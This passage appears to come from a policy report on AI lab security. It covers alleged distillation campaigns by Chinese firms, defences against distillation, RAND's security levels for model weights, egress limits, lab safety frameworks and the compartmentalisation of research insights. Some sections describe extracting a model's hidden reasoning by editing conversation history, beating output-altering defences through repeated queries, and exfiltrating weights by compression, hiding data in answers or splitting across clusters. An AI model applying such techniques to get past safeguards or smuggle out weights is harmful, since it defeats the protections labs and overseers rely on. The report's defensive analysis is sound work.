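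The activity continued after the February disclosure. In a letter to US senators dated 10 June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of a larger campaign, with more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters. Each account averaged about 1,150 exchanges over the 45 days, or about 26 a day. A programmer using a coding assistant could easily send that many, so a lab that checks accounts one at a time might not notice anything unusual.

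### The advisory of 8 September 2026

The US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI have since made broader accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. In their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies allege that the companies have extracted billions of tokens in total from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They call distillation "the critical core" of the companies' model development, but people familiar with Chinese developers dispute this.

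The advisory lists the American models that each company allegedly copied and often what it wanted from them. Moonshot AI, for example, allegedly used Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. The companies allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among teams of developers, and switched automatically to another route when a lab blocked one.

Some of the details are inconsistent. The agencies write that DeepSeek copied twelve models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. One of the twelve is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025, eight months after DeepSeek released R1. The agencies may have meant later updates to DeepSeek's models, but then the period is wrong. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away under a licence that allows almost any use. These errors are a reason not to rely on any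 single entry in the lists, but they don't refute the main accusation.

The advisory is also not fully independent of Anthropic's account. Both describe MiniMax redirecting its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, which suggests that the agencies drew partly on what the labs told them. The agencies also mention that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to develop its own software. This may break Anthropic's rules on access from China, but it is different from training another model on Claude's answers.

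The agencies say the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". American intelligence assessments normally use "likely" for a probability of 55 to 80 percent. If the advisory follows that convention, the agencies see a 20 to 45 percent chance that the government did not know. Knowing what the companies were doing is also much weaker than directing them. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies infer this awareness and present no direct evidence that the state ordered or coordinated anything.

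In the Chinese documents that Reuters reviewed, the government encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but does not tell companies to distill American models. On the public evidence, the six firms look more like commercial rivals whose conduct suits the state than companies carrying out its orders.

### What China and the companies reply

None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. China's foreign ministry called the advisory "unfounded accusations and smears" (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*).

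China's commerce ministry gave a fuller answer, reported in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, accused the United States of double standards and promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese firms. It also said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models.

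That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because many Chinese labs publish their weights under licences that allow distillation, as DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly does. In its statement, the ministry also defended distillation in general but did not answer the specific claims about false accounts and evaded restrictions. According to a US official cited by AsiaOne, however, Chinese officials told their American counterparts at private talks in Chengdu in July that they were open to acting where conduct amounted to intellectual-property theft, but they made no firm commitment.

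### Defences and their cost to honest customers

The simplest defence is to check who is opening an account. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security researchers and startups, because people most often used those routes to set up fraudulent accounts. Students and small companies therefore have to supply more proof before they can start. A proxy service can still hire real people to open accounts, so identity checks mostly make each account more expensive to obtain.

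Labs also look for groups of accounts that behave alike. They can compare payment details and timing, or notice when hundreds of accounts send variations of the same request. The advisory recommends watching for new accounts that go straight to their maximum usage, though a company that has just launched a product may do the same. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that each common method of collecting a model's reasoning also has harmless uses, which makes detection difficult.

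Even an accurate detector can flag many honest customers. Suppose a lab has a million accounts, of which 24,000 are fraudulent, and its detector catches 90 percent of those while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the rest. It would flag 21,600 fraudulent accounts and 9,760 honest ones, so nearly a third of the flagged accounts would be honest. If the lab banned them all automatically, it would lose thousands of honest customers.

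Another defence is to withhold the model's reasoning or show only a summary. This gives copiers less to train on, but makes it harder for honest users to see where an answer went wrong. Anthropic sends developers Claude's reasoning in encrypted form, and the developers' software returns it with each new message so that Claude can continue where it left off. Some users found they could get Claude to print the hidden reasoning by editing the earlier part of a conversation.

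Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes the remedy. Its system now checks that the reasoning comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it, and returns an error if it doesn't. The check applies to all developer accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and to accounts opened since 31 August 2026 on several other models. Developers who shorten old conversations or change tools partway through may have to rewrite their software. They can drop the affected reasoning instead, but Claude may then produce much more text, which they would have to pay for.

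Even with encryption and this check, a customer can still ask the model to write out a plausible line of reasoning for an answer it has already given, as Anthropic says DeepSeek did. This reasoning may differ from what the model actually used, but it can still be good training material.

A lab can also alter its model's answers to make them less useful for training other models. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it altered answers to suspected copiers without telling them. Researchers objected that hidden changes could distort their tests of the model. Anthropic apologised and began openly redirecting suspicious requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to WinBuzzer (2026).

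Three months later, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended that labs secretly alter their answers to suspected copiers, for example by making the reasoning shallower or changing the style. They reasoned that anyone who knew about the change would move to another account, but said labs should inform safety researchers and outside evaluators. The Next Web objects that a customer wrongly suspected of copying would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. The visible switch is fairer to that customer, who can complain, but it lets copiers test what triggers it. An undisclosed drop in quality could do real harm where the answers support medical or safety work.

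Finally, labs can tell one another what they find. If a copier spreads its requests over four labs and several cloud providers, each may see only a small number of them. Anthropic says it shares technical signs of distillation with other labs, cloud providers and the authorities. The advisory recommends much more of this sharing, but SecureWorld notes that the advisory does not specify who should organise it or what legal protection the companies would have. Sharing also makes mistakes more harmful, because an honest customer whom one lab flags could lose access to several.

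### How well the defences work

Academic researchers have mostly tested methods that alter a model's outputs, because they can do this without a lab's customer records. *DistillGuard* (2026) compared nine defensive set-ups on three sets of test questions. Most of the set-ups gave limited protection, even against a copier who only asked questions and trained on the answers.

Some newer methods do better. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, had a language model reword the teacher's reasoning. Simple rewriting instructions made the text much less useful to a student without making the teacher's own answers worse. The team could also plant a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, and reliably detect it in the student with almost no false alarms. A watermark could give a lab evidence against a specific rival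 model, which the public accusations so far lack, but it would not prevent copying.

*Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* (2026) covers cases where customers can see the probabilities a model assigns to each word. Its method alters these probabilities to remove information that helps train a student model to copy the original, while largely preserving the original's accuracy on its tasks. Labs that already hide the probabilities would gain less from it.

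Real copiers are likely to be harder to stop than those in the experiments. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) points out that earlier studies assumed a copier who sends each question once and accepts the first answer. It proposes testing defences against copiers limited by both the number of different questions they have and the total number of requests they can send. With 28.8 million exchanges, the number in the Alibaba accusation, a copier could ask a million questions nearly 29 times each. It could then discard answers that looked altered, or keep those on which most attempts agreed.

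The best public sign that defences against distillation slow anyone down in practice is a delay at Z.AI. The company had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but did not, though it released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that month. One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This explanation rests on one anonymous source, and large models often run late for other reasons.

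### The April memo and the pending bills

The US government began to treat distillation as a national security problem in spring 2026. On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent a memo to federal agencies. In it he accused foreign entities, mostly in China, of using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" to extract abilities from American models, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. PC Gamer reports that the government plans to share information with AI companies and help them coordinate. China's embassy called the claims "pure slander".

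The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act by 43 votes to 0. The bill would have the government assess foreign copying of closed American models and publish a list of those responsible. According to a summary by FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill, those listed would also be eligible for sanctions and for the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American goods. The House had still not passed the bill in mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to act. A separate bipartisan bill from October would have the federal standards agency, NIST, write guidance on the problem, according to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026).

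Supporters of the bill argue that existing law leaves a gap. Export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation, according to Osmonbekov (2026). The Center for Data Innovation, an American think tank, doubts that computer-crime and trade-secret laws are enough against organised copying on this scale, but it wants the bill changed to avoid discouraging legitimate research. As introduced, one of the bill's definitions covers any foreign entity that extracts a closed model's abilities "outside of authorized model training practices" (U.S. Congress). That could include a university group in an allied country as well as a Chinese company.

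Sanctions might also achieve little. Just Security recommends them because the labs' own defences have not changed the copiers' behaviour. But the Commerce Department had already put Z.AI on the Entity List in January 2025, for other reasons, and if the advisory is right, Z.AI later distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5. The listing restricts what American companies may ship to Z.AI, but it does not stop a proxy service from selling it answers. Broader financial sanctions could do more harm, especially to companies with large businesses abroad, such as Alibaba, but they would also invite the countermeasures that China has promised. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of October, the US government had not put any company on the list over distillation.

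### Whether copying answers is theft

People who call the practice theft argue that a lab may spend hundreds of millions of dollars to give a model an ability, while a rival can obtain part of it for the price of asking the model questions. The accused companies also allegedly lied about who they were, and trade-secret law counts misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret.

The main difficulty in treating this copying as theft is that a model's ordinary answers are not secret. The lab sells them, and customers may publish them. Copyright is of little help, since American law does not protect text that a machine wrote without meaningful human authorship. The copier could also defend its conduct as reverse engineering. The lab can still claim breach of contract and perhaps fraud in opening the accounts. At the Chengdu talks, US officials said only that some of the activity could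 amount to theft.

Critics add that American labs trained their own models on other people's writing without asking. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. Fortune (2026) describes the resulting argument as being about where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. This criticism may weaken the labs' moral claim, but it doesn't settle whether copying their models is allowed, because the two cases differ in law. A judge had found that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, whereas a customer who signs up with a lab accepts its terms.

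A lab's strongest claim of trade-secret theft probably concerns its model's hidden reasoning. The lab does not sell this reasoning, encrypts it and blocks known ways of extracting it, which helps show that it took reasonable measures to keep it secret. A rival that used false accounts to get around those measures would find it harder to defend its copying as reverse engineering than one that had only saved the answers it paid for.

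## Protecting the model file

Stealing a model's weights gives a thief the model itself, which is more than a rival gets by training an imitation on its answers. Two well-known sets of weights have already leaked. Meta gave its first LLaMA model to selected researchers in 2023, and about a week later someone posted it online for anyone to download. In January 2024, Mistral AI's chief executive confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models. According to RAND, at least one and arguably both of these leaks permanently released one of the most capable models of its time. Both leaks came through outsiders whom the developer had trusted with a copy, so a lab that wants to protect its weights first has to know where every copy is.

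### RAND's five security levels

For its 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to armed break-ins, and worked out which defences would stop each grade of attacker. From this it defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each of which includes all the measures of the levels below it.

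| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic encryption, two-factor logins, a record of who opens sensitive files |
| SL2 | Individual professional hackers | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; monitoring of copies; physical security keys for sensitive access; tests by outside specialists |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders acting alone | Few people with access; approval by more than one person; hardened interfaces; an insider-threat programme |
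| SL4 | Most operations by leading cyber powers | Isolated storage; limits on outgoing data built into hardware; confidential computing |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest states | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; very few trusted suppliers of hardware and software |

The largest change for researchers comes at SL3. They may need to question a model, train it further or study how it works, but hardly any of this requires a copy of the file. A hardened interface accepts a few kinds of request, runs them where the weights are stored and returns only the results. If opening the file also requires a second person's approval, neither a dishonest employee nor a hacker with one stolen account can do it alone.

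RAND also recommends two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a one in three chance of getting past each layer. If the layers are independent, the chance of getting past them all is one in 9 at SL3, one in 81 at SL4 and one in 6,561 at SL5. But if one administrator's account controlled four of the layers, a thief who took over that account could get past all four.

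Spending more on one kind of defence does not make up for a gap in another. A lab with excellent software security could still lose its weights to a cleaner who plugs in a malicious cable. RAND found one such cable on sale for $180 that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

The levels are benchmarks for planning, and nobody certifies labs against them. RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state's best operation. Some also insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others called cutting access that far unnecessary or unworkable.

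### What an egress limit can stop

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a protected network in a given time. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposed in 2024 using one to protect model weights. His proposal relies on the weights being far larger than the text a model writes.

An egress limit, which caps how fast data can leave a network, protects a model's weights but does almost nothing to protect algorithmic insights, which take up far less space. If the weights fill one terabyte (10^12 bytes) and the limit is 10 kilobytes (10^4 bytes) a second, a thief who used the whole allowance would need 10^12 / 10^4 = 10^8 seconds, or about three years, to copy them. By then the model would be out of date, and the lab would have had three years to notice the theft. Under the same limit, a thief could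 copy a 5-kilobyte description of a new training method in half a second.

A thief can shorten the three years by compressing the file first. Developers often store each of a model's numbers in 16 bits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites preliminary work by Brown and Mazeika suggesting that a thief could probably cut this to about one bit. The compressed model would perform worse, but the thief could recover some of the lost performance with further training. At 10 kilobytes a second, a one-terabyte file compressed to a sixteenth of its size would take about 72 days to steal. A lab should therefore base its limit on the size of the smallest useful copy of the model, which may be much smaller than the file on its servers.

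Serving customers is a bigger problem, because every answer has to leave the network. If a customer receives 50 tokens a second and each token takes about four bytes, that customer uses 200 bytes a second. The trade-off then looks like this:

| Limit per second | Customers served at once | Time to take one terabyte | Time after sixteenfold compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kilobytes | 50 | 3 years | 72 days |
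| 1 megabyte | 5,000 | 12 days | 17 hours |
| 100 megabytes | 500,000 | Under 3 hours | 10 minutes |

A limit that works well for a research team would cripple a popular chatbot. The lab can give each group of machines its own limit, but a thief who controlled 100 groups could take a different hundredth of the file from each.

Labs can fit more legitimate traffic within the limit by compressing their answers. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that text compresses much better than weights generally do. If a lab could shrink its answers to a tenth of their size before sending them out, it could serve ten times as many customers under the same limit. The paper also suggests keeping the most capable model behind a very tight limit, where it only answers short questions from a weaker model outside, which writes the full reply. Customers would lose some quality whenever the weaker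 model asked the wrong question or misunderstood the answer.

A patient thief could also hide small pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking outgoing answers for signs of this. It also recommends that the network release a message only in reply to an incoming request. A thief inside the network then needs an accomplice who keeps sending requests from outside, and the lab can look for that accomplice among its customers.

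Egress limits work best when the hardware enforces them, because a hacker who has taken over the software could otherwise switch them off. Even then, they cover only the cables they are attached to, so someone could still carry a disk out of the building or copy a forgotten backup in another data centre.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some called them an extremely useful defence that need not interfere with legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. The experts may have disagreed partly because they had different systems in mind, since a limit is much less disruptive on a cluster that holds an unreleased model than on one that serves the public.

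### Towards a level 5 standard

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve with existing technology. Since then, a non-profit called the SL5 Task Force has begun to write a standard for it. The group brings together lab decision-makers, national security leaders, data-centre operators and chip providers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Its goal is that by 2028 or 2029 labs will be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

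The first draft of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) places one protected area inside another. The outer area is a network that may link several buildings but has no connection to the internet. Inside it are "weight enclaves", which hold the machines that train, run or study the protected models. Each enclave occupies a single site, runs only code that staff have tested and digitally signed, and uses hardware to limit outgoing data. Anything too large for the limit must leave on an encrypted drive.

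The drives could seriously hinder training. Some labs want to spread a training run over several data centres, which must exchange large amounts of data during the run. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some kinds of training might work with one exchange a day by courier, but call the idea speculative. A fast connection between enclaves would solve the problem, but the researchers are unsure whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against a leading state, even with two encryption devices from different suppliers.

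The chips are not ready either. Nvidia's Blackwell processors can protect a model's data in memory, but they rely on the server's main processor to do so, and the manufacturer does not promise protection against physical attacks on the hardware. New security features take years to design into a chip. The draft therefore concentrates on buildings, hardware and other things a lab would have to order long before it needed them.

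The task force mainly has in mind a lab whose models can do most of its AI research. Such a lab would get more of its models' value from using them internally, so it could keep the best ones in an enclave without having to serve millions of customers from there. Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. If both timetables hold, SL5 will be available about when it is first needed, or a year late.

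In August 2026, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* set out a design for SL5 data centers that only run finished models. The design includes data diodes (devices that physically allow information to flow in only one direction) and communication rules that engineers can prove correct mathematically. It covers the case that the task force's draft largely avoids, in which people outside the data center need a steady supply of answers from the model.

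The draft standard's named contributors include the security chief of OpenAI and the deputy security chief of Anthropic, who would have to apply it if their companies adopted it. Thiergart and colleagues say that contributors do not necessarily endorse all of the standard, and neither company has to follow it.

### What the labs have promised

The labs make their main public promises about protecting weights in their safety frameworks, which link stronger security to more dangerous capabilities. Meta published a Frontier AI Framework in February 2025, and OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework in April. The xAI Risk Management Framework came out in August, before the company became SpaceXAI, and Google DeepMind updated its Frontier Safety Framework in September. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the newest of the five, in a version dated 8 July 2026.

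| Lab and date | Promise about weights | Attackers left out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Keep or improve its current "ASL-3" protections | Sophisticated insiders, and insiders working for a state |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A "High" security standard for models with high-risk abilities; no further development of "Critical" ones until it has defined a standard for them | Not set out by RAND grade |
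| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Recommended levels from SL2 for several kinds of misuse to SL4 for models that could automate AI research | At SL2, insiders and most state groups; at SL4, top-priority state operations |
| Meta, February 2025 | Protection against hacking as far as technically feasible and commercially practicable | None named |
| xAI, August 2025 | Enough security to stop a motivated attacker without state backing | States |

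Labs revise these documents often (Anthropic published five versions between February and July 2026), so the 2025 entries for the other labs may not match their current policies.

The promises are hard to compare because the labs measure them differently. Google DeepMind's framework is the easiest to judge, since anyone can look up what RAND recommends at SL2. RAND warns that SL2 does not cover insiders, whom it calls one of the biggest risks to a lab at that level. Meta promises protection only where it is commercially practicable, which lets Meta decide how much protection is too expensive.

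These frameworks also focus mostly on catastrophic misuse, such as help with making biological weapons, and base security levels on how much harm a stolen model could do. They might require only modest protection for a model that could save a foreign competitor billions of dollars but would be of little use to a terrorist. Labs have commercial reasons to protect such a model better, but they have made fewer public promises to do so.

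### How Anthropic changed its policy

In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security promise in ASL-3, its name for a set of stronger protections. The promise had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Eight days before first applying ASL-3 to a model, Claude Opus 4, the company extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state.

Anthropic said it designed ASL-3 mainly to guard against many people using an unrestricted model to make weapons. It argued that such people would be more likely to trick the model into helping them than to steal it, and that relatively few employees could steal it. This argument is reasonable for weapons misuse but much less convincing for espionage, because a state that wants the model needs only one of those employees.

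The revision of February 2026 was much larger. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund write that the earlier policy specified the protections Anthropic needed at each level of capability and included a commitment to pause development. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Protection roughly at RAND's SL4 is now one of the industry recommendations. Anthropic recommends it for models that could replace a lab's research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress, and for models that could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. But it says it "cannot commit" to following these recommendations on its own.

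Anthropic plans "moonshot" research into protection against the best-resourced attackers. It also plans to keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders. The company will grade itself on these public goals, but says they are not hard commitments.

Anthropic accepts stricter duties under two conditions. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of every competitor with a highly capable model, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. If all its competitors can make such a case, it will match them. Both conditions depend on what Anthropic knows about other companies, so outsiders will find it hard to tell when either applies.

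Anthropic defends the change by arguing that if one careful lab stopped to improve its security while others carried on, the least careful labs would set the pace. The blogger Zvi objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Both points can be true, because a promise that holds only if competitors make the same one may be more realistic but gives employees, investors and governments much less to plan around.

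### What outsiders have been able to check

Labs have disclosed some of their security measures. When Anthropic introduced ASL-3 in May 2025, it reported more than 100 security controls, including preliminary egress limits, which restrict how much data can leave, and a requirement that two people approve access to weights. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* also names Anthropic as a user of egress limits. OpenAI wrote in June 2024 that several people had to approve access to its research weights, and that its research network could connect only to approved internet addresses. A thief who had taken over an approved address could get around that kind of restriction, but an egress limit would still restrict how much data they could take.

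xAI said in its framework that it already had enough security to stop a motivated attacker without state backing. This is xAI's own assessment, and the other disclosures also come from the companies themselves. A list of measures does not show how well they work. For example, requiring two people to approve access adds little protection if the second approves every request without reading it.

Anthropic now publishes more about its protections than it used to. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers its models as a group and includes an appendix on the security of their weights. According to the report, Claude Opus 4.6 had the stronger ASL-3 protections, while Claude Sonnet 4 and other less capable models had less extensive ones. Anthropic leaves some material out of the public version, so readers have to take part of the account on trust.

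An outside reviewer could close some of that gap. Under the July policy, Anthropic must have at least one independent expert review any risk report that covers models able to automate AI research, if the public version omits important information. The policy requires reviewers to have experience in testing models for dangerous abilities, but not in stopping spies. Anthropic also promises a yearly outside check on whether it followed its procedures, but that check will not assess the results. Anthropic could pass both reviews without anyone having tested its security by trying to steal the weights.

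A test in which a team tries to steal the weights would give better evidence of how well they are protected. RAND recommends that well-funded outside teams with access to the system's design and code attack it at SL3, and that labs run practice thefts of the weights at SL4. A lab could publish who ran the test, what the team knew at the start and how far it got, but withhold the details of any weakness until the lab had fixed it.

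### Why the top level probably needs government help

Some parts of SL5, such as knowledge of the attackers, are hard for a company to obtain without a government's help. Most of the top-level state attacks that several of RAND's experts knew of stayed secret, so a lab that relies on published reports is preparing for attacks that failed or were discovered.

Thiergart and colleagues write that the strongest NSA-certified network encryption devices and a government programme that certifies trusted chip factories are available only to the US government and its contractors. Private employers have less power than governments to check applicants' pasts, and the draft does not settle whether companies can vet staff well enough on their own. RAND's list of possible attacks includes a military takeover of the site, which no company could resist.

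*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, the lead author on RAND's 2024 report, proposes a national programme to reach SL5. Nevo expects AI to give less well-resourced attackers abilities that only states have now, so defences against states would become useful against many more people. But government officials who provide secret intelligence and equipment will want a say in how a lab uses them, and a company with staff and customers around the world may not want to depend so heavily on one government.

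### What NSPM-11 orders

President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* on 5 June 2026. Most of it is about getting AI to soldiers and intelligence officers quickly, but one paragraph orders agencies to help protect the most advanced American AI. The paragraph gives the defence and energy departments, the director of national intelligence and the NSA 120 days, until 3 October, to develop partnerships with "willing" companies.

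The memorandum lists help that these partnerships "may include":

- threat intelligence
- joint exercises in which specialists attack AI systems to find weaknesses
- assistance with vetting staff
- joint security research that companies could not undertake alone
- better physical and digital security at data centres
- technical support like that given to defence contractors

The list closely matches what labs seem to need for SL5. But agencies could meet the deadline for developing partnerships while offering only some of this help, and no company has to accept any. The memorandum provides no new money, since everything in it depends on the funds that Congress makes available. Agencies had a separate deadline of 3 September for a plan to give the government enough advanced computing, including high-security AI facilities. These facilities are for the government's own use, although private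 labs could learn from how it builds them.

A lab's relations with the government could affect how much help it gets. The same memorandum tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, for example by keeping the ability to disable or change a model that the military relies on. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year, and sharing threat intelligence is one of the permitted reasons. A lab in a dispute with the Pentagon could therefore still receive warnings about spies, but only if an agency head granted an exception.

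The government has since given labs at least one piece of help of this kind. In September the NSA, CISA and the FBI published their advisory on distillation, which describes signs of copying that labs could look for. The memorandum mentions distillation, but the agencies could have published the advisory without the memorandum. Partnerships to vet staff or share secret intelligence would be much less visible, so the public will struggle to judge how well the agencies have carried out the order.

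### Whether security is keeping up

The argument that labs protect their weights too weakly rests largely on the labs' own statements. Anthropic thinks the whole industry would probably need SL4 once models can automate AI research. Thiergart and colleagues report that its chief executive has said AI may be only one or two years from building its own successor. To reach SL4 in that time, a lab at SL3 would have to add isolated storage, hardware limits and two more independent layers of security. RAND warned in 2024 that some of the work for the highest levels could take years, and advised organisations in a hurry to start it before finishing the lower levels.

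Labs could reply, with some justification, that today's models do not yet need that much protection and that security slows research. RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures that would most harm productivity and company culture, and a lab that falls far behind its competitors will no longer have the weights that most need protecting. But the first argument gets weaker with each new model, and a lab that later decides a stolen model was important cannot undo the theft.

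Anthropic's stronger argument is that a lab that paused alone might lose its lead to a rival with worse security, and a foreign state could then steal the rival's model instead. This supports common rules for all the leading labs, which Anthropic says it wants. It is a weaker excuse for delaying the cheaper measures. A lab would not fall behind its rivals by reducing the number of people with access to its weights, setting tight egress limits on unreleased models and paying outsiders to attempt a theft.

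## Protecting what people know

Security controls can keep a model file on a lab's servers, but a lab can protect what its researchers remember only by choosing carefully whom it hires, deciding who learns a method and watching for signs that someone is passing it on. The fullest public guide to these measures is the 2026 study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, which adapts RAND's five security levels, designed for model weights, to algorithmic insights.

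### How RAND ranked the threats

The study relies on the judgement of 20 experts. Before a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, RAND asked them whether each grade of attacker could use each route into a lab, and how well each level of defence would hold. Ten came to the workshop and ten took part remotely. RAND also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. The researchers combined the experts' yes-or-no ratings of each route into scores from 1 to 5, then compared the attackers' scores with the defences' to find levels of defence that were too weak or too strong.

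The resulting list has 44 attack routes in nine categories:

| Category | Routes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 3 | Using a flaw in software that staff have not updated |
| Stealing logins | 3 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password |
| Breaking the access system | 2 | Getting past a faulty login check |
| Going around the access system | 2 | Finding a forgotten copy of a file |
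| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Getting secrets out of a coding assistant |
| Human intelligence | 7 | Bribing, seducing or questioning staff |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 9 | Hiding a microphone in a meeting room |
| Physical access | 9 | Reading a screen over someone's shoulder |
| Supply chain | 4 | Tampering with software the lab installs |

RAND carried over 38 of these from its work on model weights. The six new ones are elicitation, former employees, surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, reading over someone's shoulder, and planting training data that later makes a model leak secrets. Most of the six would be nearly useless for stealing a terabyte of weights, but a spy can learn a method from a glimpse of a whiteboard.

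The workshop's participants worried most about human intelligence, which means getting information through people, and especially about employees who unknowingly reveal something in casual conversation. They also thought that even an amateur with $1,000 could exploit former employees, exposed passwords, badly configured systems and tampered software, because these routes depend on the defender's mistakes.

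The method has several weaknesses. Only one of the 20 participants came from AI research, while three specialised in human intelligence attacks and most of the others in security. The group was therefore better placed to judge how a spy might approach a researcher than how much a restriction would slow the researcher down. The study also added up yes-or-no answers, which shows how many experts think an attack is possible but not how often it happens. The appendix cited for the full scores is about compartmentalisation and contains no scores, so readers cannot see how far human intelligence attacks scored above the other categories.

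The workshop also took place about a year and a half before AISI reported that AI models could break into a well-defended simulated network unaided. Experts rating the same routes today might worry more about hacking. They would still have reason to take human intelligence seriously, because better software does not prevent researchers from revealing what they know in conversation.

### From need-to-know to isolated sites

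RAND calls its grades for insights "insight security levels", or ISL1 to ISL5. Like the levels for weights, on which they build, they are cumulative. Compartmentalisation starts at ISL2 and gets stricter from there:

| Level | Who can learn a sensitive method | How the lab enforces this | New rules for staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Any employee with a login | Ordinary passwords and second login factors | Few |
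| ISL2 | Teams that need it | Managers' judgement, access by job role | Security training, exit procedures, protection for whistleblowers |
| ISL3 | People on a named list | Codewords, special confidentiality agreements, logged transfers | Background screening, monitoring of unusual behaviour, spot checks, no personal devices |
| ISL4 | A list on which nobody can open the most sensitive material alone | Separate encryption keys for each compartment | Approval for foreign travel, reporting of relationships, searches at exits |
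| ISL5 | People who work in that compartment only | Isolated sites with no digital link between them | Government-style clearance, no remote work, possibly living on site |

At ISL3, the lab's login system decides who may enter each compartment, so a hacker who takes over that system could add themselves to every access list. At ISL4, each compartment has its own encryption key, so a hacker with full control of one team's servers learns nothing about another team's method. The operating system also tracks sensitive files, so copies and extracts keep the original's restrictions. Each recipient's copy carries a hidden mark that lets the lab trace a leaked document to that recipient.

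This encryption can't stop a researcher who has read the method from repeating it in conversation, in their own words and without the hidden mark. For this reason, the higher levels add many rules about travel, relationships and visitors, and RAND expects ISL4 and ISL5 to change how a whole organisation works.

### One training method at a lab of 1,000 people

Suppose a lab of 1,000 people develops a training recipe that saves a large share of its compute. RAND follows a similar recipe through each level, along with an imaginary Dr Chen, who works on training data. She needs to know how well the recipe works with different mixtures of data, but not how it works. The headcounts below are invented, because RAND gives none. The last column shows the chance of at least one leak in a given year if each person who knows the recipe has an independent one in 1,000 chance of leaking it that year.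 For n people, this is 1 − 0.999^n.

| Level | People who can read the full recipe | What Dr Chen receives | Chance of a leak in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | All 1,000 | The full recipe | 63% |
| ISL2 | 60: the team of 40, plus 20 engineers and managers who use it | A summary from the team's leader | 6% |
| ISL3 | 35 on a named list | A summary without the techniques, through a logged channel | 3% |
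| ISL4 | 12, and no one alone for the most sensitive files | The same summary, after two approvals, with a hidden mark | 1% |

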